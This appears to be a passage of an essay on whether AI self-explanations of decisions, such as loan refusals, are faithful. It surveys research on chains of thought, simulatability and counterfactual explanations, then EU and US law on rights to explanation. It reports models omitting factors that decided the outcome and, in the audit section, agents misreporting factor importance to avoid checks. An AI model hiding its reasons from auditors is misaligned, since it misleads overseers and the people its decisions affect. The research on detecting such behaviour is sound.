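The same silence from DeepSeek-R1 leaves a chance of 38% or 20%, depending on whose experiment we use.

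The assumption that a model never names an irrelevant factor favors the lender. A model might list everything in the file, including facts that don't affect its decision. If it named relevant and irrelevant factors equally often, 25% of the time, its failure to mention a factor would leave the chance that the factor mattered at 50%. A mention would also be weaker evidence. If the model named 25% of relevant factors and 10% of irrelevant ones, a factor it named would have a 71% chance of having mattered, rather than the 100% chance under the original assumption.

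The lender also cannot simply apply a rate from these experiments to its own model, because they used exam questions and the researchers chose each hint and knew what effect to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which judges explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour, also found that chains of thought omitted important parts of a decision when nobody had planted a hint. The lender could get a more relevant rate by planting notes, postcodes and earlier decisions in test applications and running them through its own model.

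Rerunning the decision and reading the reasoning each time may not help much either. If a model influenced by the postcode had an independent 25% chance of naming it in each run, 16 runs without a mention would lower the chance that it mattered from 50% to about 1%. But the runs may not be independent. The small models Zaman and Srivastava tested almost never named some types of hint, however many times they were run. If the same is true of the lender's model and the postcode, 16 runs without a mention are barely more informative than one. The lender would learn more by changing the postcode and checking how often the model still refuses.

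## Prediction experiments: does an explanation tell what the model will do next?

A lender can also test its model's explanations without planting anything in the file. Suppose the model's explanation gives the debt ratio of 0.45 as the main reason for refusing the applicant. Another applicant has the same ratio but has been in her job for 14 months instead of 10. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to refuse her too. If the model approves her, the explanation was a poor guide to how it decides.

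Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on it and applied it to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They prefer it to planted hints because newer models increasingly ignore the hints, which leaves little to measure. Their test has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
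2. The researchers choose a similar case.
3. A second model, the predictor, reads the first question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the similar case.
4. The predictor also makes a guess with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the similar case, and the researchers score both guesses.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from an existing dataset and differed in at most two features. Using existing cases avoids unrealistic combinations of features, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, which can distort attribution scores. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

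The measure is called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is about 0.27. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they lowered accuracy.

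All 18 models had a positive overall NSG, from 11% to 37%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. The NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%.

Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations with chains of thought, using the Qwen 3 models. The explanations were better for predicting what the models would do, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. One possible reason is that the models were prompted to give the important factors in their explanations, whereas a chain of thought mixes those factors with other text.

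### Explanations from other models

A predictor might do better with any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
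| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One pair of cases about staff turnover shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its answer better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than three years, and Claude's stressed her low pay in a junior job. In the similar case, the employee had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

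Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations were consistently better than other models' explanations for predicting its behavior, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Other models' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit without access to the workings of the model being explained, so most of the gain is weak evidence that a model can report its own reasons.

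Part of the gain came from reducing a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they wrongly expected the first model's answer to change in 17% to 39% of the pairs where it stayed the same. Explanations lowered this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors, which had less of this bias, gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

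### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, and the rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. These figures may overstate the harm, because they can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

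In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes. The stated principle still favoured the barrier, which would now kill four women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the four men.

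Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way, which makes chance less likely. Both models chose the option that killed the men in both versions.

Another example is closer to a loan decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, mainly because she was an executive. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status. When the researchers changed the description to a divorced black woman, the model predicted that she earned less. The explanation clearly left something out, but because both facts changed at once, the test can't show whether race, marital status or the combination mattered. An investigator would also have to change each one separately.

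Across the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated reasoning and weren't hiding bias. This is somewhat reassuring about models in general, but it doesn't help the woman in the example.

### Human readers

All of these predictors were language models, but in a real dispute a loan officer or a judge would have to read the explanation. For *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and guessed its answer to a follow-up, first without an explanation and then with one.

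With the explanations, people's accuracy in predicting what GPT-4 would do rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations were plausible but did little to improve people's predictions.

Some explanations led people to make wrong predictions. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. People predicted better when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question.

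The language models that Hong and Roth used as judges gained far more from explanations, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. The judge's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Gains like those Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to a lender's loan officers.

### Training a model to report on itself

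Developers can train models to describe their own decisions more accurately. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied how heavily a model weights different attributes when it chooses between two options. They invented preferences for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat and had a random weight for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character without showing it the weights, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

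The researchers analysed the model's choices statistically to find the weights it actually used. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original GPT-4o, which hadn't learned these preferences, scored only 0.10, so the trained model wasn't relying on common sense. The researchers then trained that model further on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, and the correlation rose to 0.74.

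A lender would care more about preferences that a model already has. For 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught GPT-4o, the same training raised the correlation between stated and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71. Squaring these correlations shows that the stated weights accounted for about 21% of the variation in the actual weights before the training and about 50% after it.

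Common sense could help GPT-4o describe its ordinary preferences, because they are not random. Plunkett and colleagues note that even for the random weights, learning the preferences might also have taught the model to describe them correctly, and they don't claim that it was introspecting.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to a counterfactual test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: B", then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way to predict Qwen3-8B's answers, reached 58.1%.

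This is a much bigger advantage for self-knowledge than the one in the swapped-explanation test. But the training covered one simple kind of hint, and the researchers had to remove hints and rerun the model many times to produce the correct answers for training. The trained copy is also a different model from the one that answered the questions. If a lender trained its loan model this way, the copy's account of an earlier refusal would be a prediction about another system. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes uses people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods, including explicit counterfactual experiments.

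### Checking the stated factors

A lender can ask its model to rate each factor's importance and then check the ratings by changing the factors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had five models rate factors from 0 to 1. For each factor, they ran three altered versions of the question and recorded how often the answer changed.

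One question described an engineering interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John was good at maths. Its ratings were far from the test results:

| Factor | Stated importance | Share of altered versions that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (here, gender) | 0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0 | 1 |
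| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The researchers score the ratings by squaring the five differences, averaging them and subtracting the result from 1. This gives 0.14, where 1 would be perfect.

The model rated gender at 0 although changing it changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as suppression of a demographic factor, but it doesn't prove bias. For questions of this type, their method swaps identity attributes between the two people. The paper doesn't print the altered text, but if the swap made Helen the one who did well, the correct answer would change, and so would an unbiased model's answer. To test for sex discrimination, a lender has to change the applicant's sex and leave her finances alone.

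### Why some checks must ignore the report

Every check takes time and money, so an auditor might concentrate on the factors rated as important in the model's explanation. If the explanation lists debt and job tenure, the auditor tests those two but not the postcode. Any effect of the postcode then goes undetected, whether its omission was a mistake or deliberate.

This way of choosing checks can also reward a model for leaving factors out, if the developer trains the model on its audit scores. When the auditor checks a factor, the model's expected penalty is

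$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the importance it stated, $\Delta$ is the true chance that changing the factor changes the answer, and $n$ is the number of altered versions. The second term is there because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of $\Delta$. Suppose the postcode changes the answer half the time and the auditor runs three versions. A model that truthfully states 0.5 still expects to lose 0.25/3, or about 0.08, whenever the auditor checks that factor. If it states 0, the auditor doesn't check and it loses nothing.

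In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that maximised its score falsely reported that 37% of factors had no importance. When the researchers chose 10% of the checks without looking at the report, the agent reported about 98% of factors truthfully, and the total number of checks stayed the same.

Real models also chose to hide factors when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each option. They adapted much less without those figures, so the incentive is mainly a concern for future models. A simpler problem already exists, which is that the auditor never tests the factors the model omits.

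The 10% rule works better for finding a pattern than for settling a complaint. If an auditor can check two of five factors per decision and spreads 10% of the checks evenly across all five, a postcode that the model rates at 0 has a 4% chance of being checked in each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the auditor would check postcodes about 40 times, which may be enough to reveal a problem. But the auditor probably would not have checked the postcode in the particular decision that an applicant disputes.

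### What would have changed the answer

A loan officer could instead ask the model what would have led it to approve the applicant. If it answers that a debt ratio of 0.38 would have been enough, the officer can enter 0.38 and see whether the model approves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on ten open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited version.

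The largest models usually succeeded and the smallest often failed. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own classification 4% of the time, and the largest did so 89% of the time. Across the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The researchers also asked the models to list the words behind their classification before editing. The edits then tended to be smaller and to overlap more with the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't consistently work better. For film reviews, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's overlap rose from 43% to 60%, while its success rate fell from 92% to 82%. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a person while describing the model less well.

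This kind of self-explanation is useful because the lender can check it on the applicant's own file. But an edit that changes the decision shows only one change that would have been enough. Rewriting a bad review as a good one will reverse the output of most classifiers, whichever words they rely on. Likewise, if the model approves the applicant at a ratio of 0.38, it might also have approved her at 0.45 with a different postcode.

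### From the average to one refusal

The applicant is disputing a single refusal, but the NSG is an average. In the example where accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.78, the explanations produced 80 more correct predictions per 1,000 pairs. They might have corrected 80 wrong guesses without making any correct ones wrong, or corrected 180 and made 100 wrong, and the NSG would be 0.27 in both cases. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

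An explanation can predict well overall and still be false for the people who have most reason to complain. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and the model's explanation is always debt. Debt was the real reason for 950 of the refusals, and postcode for the other 50. The explanation is right in 95% of cases, but people given a false explanation may be more likely to complain. If 40 of those 50 people complain, and 60 of the other 950 do, the explanation is false for 40% of the complaints.

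Averages can also understate how accurate explanations are. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary. This may have been true, but the test couldn't count it as accurate because it compared only single answers.

When Claude Opus 4.5 rated its confidence in an answer as high, its explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 when it rated its confidence as medium. These ratings could help a lender judge which explanations deserve more trust and which refusals to review first. But the result describes groups of explanations and can't show that a particular one is true.

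An instrument's average accuracy affects how much weight a single reading deserves, and the lender might point out that courts accept breathalysers on that basis. But tests of a breathalyser measure its errors on alcohol, which is the thing in dispute, whereas an NSG covers many kinds of change, few or none of which may involve the postcode. A lender that has kept the model and the file can also run the application again, while a driver's breath is gone by the time of the trial.

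If the applicant suspects that her postcode affected the decision, the lender should therefore run a counterfactual test on it, even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The test should change the postcode alone and in combination with her debt ratio and months in her job. If the model refuses her in 90 of 100 runs with her real postcode and in 20 of 100 with a different one, the postcode mattered, even if the model's explanations predict its other decisions well.

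## Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the Houston teachers: what courts require

The lender can run that test because it has the model and the file. The applicant has neither, so what she can prove depends on what the lender must legally tell her and what a judge can order it to produce. The EU's highest court dealt with both questions in a dispute over a phone contract, and a federal court in Texas faced similar ones in a dispute over teachers' jobs.

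### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found that her credit wasn't good enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the data companies hold about them. If a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her any more.

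Dun and Bradstreet Austria lost in October 2019, when an Austrian court found that it hadn't told CK enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight.

Dun & Bradstreet still sent CK nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK appealed to the city's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. The court saw clear signs that the information CK had already received was untrue. According to that information, her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

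The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company had to disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check what the company told her.

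With this information, CK could have recalculated her score and looked for signs that the company had treated her differently from other people. On the loan scorecard described earlier, the applicant would learn that her 10 months in the job earned 15 points, that perhaps anything from 6 to 11 months earns the same 15, and that her total of 60 fell short of 90. She could then redo the sum herself.

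### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. Legal scholars had disagreed for years about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation or only a weaker right to be informed. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, covering both how the automated process works and its result. It reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

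The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show her which of her data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. A complicated system doesn't excuse a company from this duty.

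Sending a formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The ruling therefore affects the items on the expert's list differently:

| What the expert wanted | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | CK must be able to tell which data the company used, and the general right of access lets her check them |
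| The formula | Not enough alone, and the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| Her value for each factor, and the intervals | Not dealt with individually, so the Vienna court has to judge whether an explanation is adequate without them |
| Other people's scores | If the company considers them protected, they go to an authority or court, which decides how much CK may see |

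The Court of Justice also said the Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The judgment does not require this kind of explanation, so companies are free to explain their decisions in other ways.

The court also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good credit on paper and the phone operator's refusal. If Dun and Bradstreet had never sent her the profile it gave the operator, she could demand it as her own personal data. If it had calculated two different results, it had to explain the difference and describe how it calculated the result behind the refusal, since even a clear account of another calculation would not be enough.

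The court in effect requires explanations to be faithful, though it doesn't use the word. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* repeats a 2017 argument that rights to explanation are weak because data protection laws don't require faithfulness. That criticism is hard to maintain now that the court has required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

A bigger weakness is that CK can check her own data but will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether the company's account of its method is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to determine for herself that the decision was really based on what the company told her, but the Court of Justice's answer includes no such right.

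### A trace, a self-explanation and a set of scores in CK's position

Suppose the invented lender is in Vienna and its refusal was fully automated. If it used the three-rule engine, somebody could turn the trace into a good explanation in a few minutes:

> We refuse applicants who have a debt ratio above 0.43 and have been in their job for less than 12 months. Your file shows a debt ratio of 0.45 and 10 months in your job. We would not have refused you if your ratio had been 0.43 or if you had been in your job for 12 months.

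A real engine might run several hundred rules on one application. The raw trace would then be the kind of step-by-step description that the court rejected, so somebody would have to pick out the lines that mattered and could easily pick too few. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* observes that American explanation duties focus more on unreadable models than on readable ones, although the failures it found were in explanations of completely readable rules.

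A language model's self-explanation would easily meet the plain-language requirement, but it may not describe the procedure the model actually applied. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was also short and easy to follow. A lender should therefore run a counterfactual test before sending customers its model's explanation.

Attribution scores such as "Debt ratio −0.24; months in job −0.15" show the applicant which of her data counted and roughly how much. They leave out that the lender used a model trained on past loans, that the lender approves people from 0.50 upwards, that she got 0.34, and that the attribution scores are relative to an average applicant. The lender can add this in two sentences, but it would have to rerun the model to tell her what would have changed the result.

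The result of a rerun also may not reveal an error in her file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Suppose she has been in her job for 14 months but the file records less than 12. Under the three-rule engine, the lender could accurately tell her either that a debt ratio of 0.43 would have changed the outcome or that 12 months in the job would have, and it chooses which to send. If it mentions only the debt ratio, she has no reason to check her start date, whereas the statement about 12 months would show her the mistake at once.

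A software fault is even harder to find this way, because a rerun repeats the fault. The counterfactual is much more useful alongside a copy of the data, which she has a separate right to under the GDPR.

### What the applicant sees and what a judge can inspect

Companies often answer requests like CK's by claiming a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

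An Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a law, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't fix the result in advance. Dun & Bradstreet might still persuade a judge to keep its formula from CK, but it can't make that decision itself.

The applicant therefore needs only the three sentences in the letter, while a judge checking whether they are true needs the rules, the inputs, the version of the model and a way to run it again. A formula or a full trace is a poor explanation for a customer, but it is excellent evidence for testing the explanation she was given. A lender that keeps only a copy of the letter will be unable to show the judge that it is accurate.

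Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that national courts handling these requests under the GDPR generally let companies describe the types of data, the main factors and the role of automation while withholding source code and exact parameters. A Dutch appeal court held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all its cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view.

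General weights are unlikely to be enough now that the Court of Justice has held that the right also covers the result in the person's own case. If a lender truthfully told the applicant that income makes up half of its assessment on average, she still would not know why 10 months in her job had counted against her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

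Human involvement makes less difference under Article 86 than under the GDPR, whose right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice has read that condition broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender could still argue that its loan officer considers each file independently. Under Article 86 the applicant wouldn't have to rebut this, because it is enough that the officer based the decision on the system's output.

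Article 86 probably won't help her much, however, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring at all, since the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. That directive covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The lender has to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision, and the applicant can ask for a review. Member states have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026. The words "only to the extent" in Article 86 leave some room to argue that it fills gaps in the directive, but there are few. Article 86 matters more for people turned down by an employer or a university.

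The start date for the AI Act's right to an explanation is confusing. The original timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July and moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

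It is unclear whether Article 86 was also postponed. The amended Article 113 postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which Article 113 doesn't list among the postponed provisions, so on a plain reading people have had the right since August. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An employer can therefore argue that no recruitment system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A rejected job applicant can reply that the legislators named the provisions they were postponing and didn't include Article 86.

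Even if she is right, the employer may struggle to answer her, because the postponed part of the Act also includes AI suppliers' duty to give their customers the information they need to interpret a system's output.

### Whether such explanations are hollow

Górski describes the technical explanations that companies offer as "a form of regulatory fiction", because they comply with the law on paper without helping anybody. Developers use attribution methods to find faults in their models, but the results mean little to customers. Górski cites research in which lawyers looked at passages where software had marked the most influential fragments. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and weren't sure how to interpret the markings.

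The paper's alternative, "justifiable AI", starts from an old distinction between how somebody reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the result, but not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding. Górski thinks a bank should do the same when it relies on a credit score, just as a court that relies on an expert has to do more than say that the expert has decided.

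Górski asks for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. The justification would make letters to customers much better, but an officer could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's debts, with correct facts and references to the contract, when the model had refused her because of her postcode. A judge's written reasons are useful partly because an appeal court can overturn the judgment if they are bad. A lender's reasons would be worth more if it had to reverse the refusal whenever they turned out to be wrong. They still wouldn't settle a complaint of discrimination, which depends on what the model used, so the applicant needs the technical explanation as well.

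*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) goes further and calls explanation rights reassuring but misleading. It argues that a legal explanation needs an intelligible cause and a justification, and that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. It also discusses the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and concludes that counterfactuals don't bridge the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision.

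The argument is stronger about justification than about causes. If the model refuses the applicant at 10 months and approves her at 14 with everything else unchanged, the lender has identified a cause of the refusal in a sense that any court would understand, but it hasn't shown that the 12-month limit is fair. Similarly, anybody could read Robodebt's averaging rule, but that didn't show the rule was fair.

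Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful about the law, arguing that parts of the GDPR could support each of the stronger kinds of evidence described earlier. The regulation gives people the right to express their point of view, which could include submitting facts the model never considered, such as the applicant's five-year contract. A right to an explanation could include letting her try other values in the model. The GDPR's preamble also calls for companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which could support telling her how often equally good models would have approved her.

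Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, because a lender would have to train several models and answer everyone who sent in new facts, and that access to the model might expose company secrets. They answer that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a company that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. The Court of Justice hasn't required this much. Its suggestion about changed data would let a lender choose one or two examples, whereas their proposal would let the applicant choose her own.

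### When the company that must explain doesn't have the evidence

The phone operator refused CK, but only Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had calculated her score. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that this problem is now common, because an automated decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and business rules that belong to different organisations.

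Suppose the invented lender buys its loan software from a small firm, and that firm sends each application to a language model run by a third company. The lender's records may contain only what went in and what came out, here 0.45, 10 and "refuse". Jankov and Piernot list what such records often omit: the model version, the prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the settings and thresholds, and any later processing of the output. The software firm would have some of this and the model company the rest.

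If the model company replaces its model in July and the applicant complains in September, the lender might rerun her file and get an approval. Without a record of which version it first used, the lender can't tell whether the first decision was a mistake, a chance result or the normal behaviour of a model that no longer exists. Górski adds that companies in such a chain may not know how the other parts work, sometimes because a supplier treats its part as a trade secret.

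The Court of Justice did not have to decide what happens when a company lacks the information. But if complexity is no excuse, a court is unlikely to sympathize with a lender that bought a system it cannot explain. The lender can protect itself with contracts that require its suppliers to identify the version behind each decision, keep that version available for reruns and cooperate if a court wants to inspect it. A small lender may have trouble getting a large model company to agree, in which case it could use a model that it can download and keep.

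### The Houston teachers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to give notice and have the tools audited for bias. When a government body makes the decision, people can also rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away their liberty or property without due process of law.

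Using secret software doesn't automatically breach that rule. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, although its owner kept the method secret. Górski notes that the decision in that case had a separate rationale, whereas the Houston teachers could lose their jobs because of the score itself.

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' progress by comparing the pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicted from earlier tests. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district.

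The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss their due process claim in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The law required the district to tell a teacher why it was dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any mistake. The district conceded that teachers couldn't independently verify their scores, but argued that the Constitution didn't entitle them to reproduce the numbers to the last decimal place.

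Smith was not persuaded, because a score could be wrong for ordinary reasons such as a typing error in the data or a fault in the code. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate an individual score when it found a mistake. Doing so would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everybody else's results. Smith called this a "house-of-cards fragility". Each score depended on all the others, so a teacher couldn't check hers without the data behind them all. CK's expert faced a milder form of the same problem when asking for other people's scores.

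The court compared the teachers with air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. By that standard, the teachers should have had a chance to check their scores, and general information about how EVAAS worked was not enough.

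The ruling let the claim go to trial but did not decide whether the district had broken the law. Smith rejected the teachers' argument that EVAAS was too unreliable for the district to use at all, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise tools. The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

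Smith also dealt with trade secrets differently from the Court of Justice. He thought that if secret scores made due process impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using them. SAS could then keep its code secret, but the district couldn't use the scores to dismiss people. In Europe, Dun & Bradstreet has to show its secrets to an authority or court, and lenders can keep using its scores. The American remedy is better for somebody who wants her job back, but the European one is more likely to reveal what the software did.

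The hypothetical applicant couldn't use the Houston ruling against a private lender, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only the government. She could use it if a public housing agency had refused her a loan she was legally entitled to.

### Proposed Rule 707

Computer output also reaches American courts when one side offers it as proof. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The side that calls an expert has to persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

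- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case

A party might try to avoid these requirements by submitting a program's output with no expert to explain it. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. If machine-generated evidence is "offered without an expert witness" and would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness presented it, the judge could admit it only if it met the same four requirements. The proposal would exempt "the output of simple scientific instruments".

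Suppose the applicant sues for discrimination, and the lender submits a printout of attribution scores in which her postcode scores near zero. Under the proposed rule, the lender would have to show that its baseline data and method could support the conclusion that her postcode had little effect on the decision. Because a different baseline can change a score from 0.5 to 0, the judge would have good reason to ask which one the lender used. The committee suggests similar questions in its explanatory note, including whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in comparable circumstances.

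A model's account of its own reasons would probably do worse. The planted-hint experiments produced very different results even for the same model, so a lender would struggle to show that its model's account came from a reliable method unless it had tested that model on similar applications. The rule would affect traces and execution logs less. A line recording that the engine read "10" and applied a 12-month rule can be understood without expertise, so Rule 702 wouldn't normally cover it if a witness read it out.

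The burden of proof would be roughly the opposite of the one under the English presumption that computers work properly, but only for this kind of expert evidence. The rule might not have applied to Horizon's branch accounts if a court had treated them as ordinary business records.

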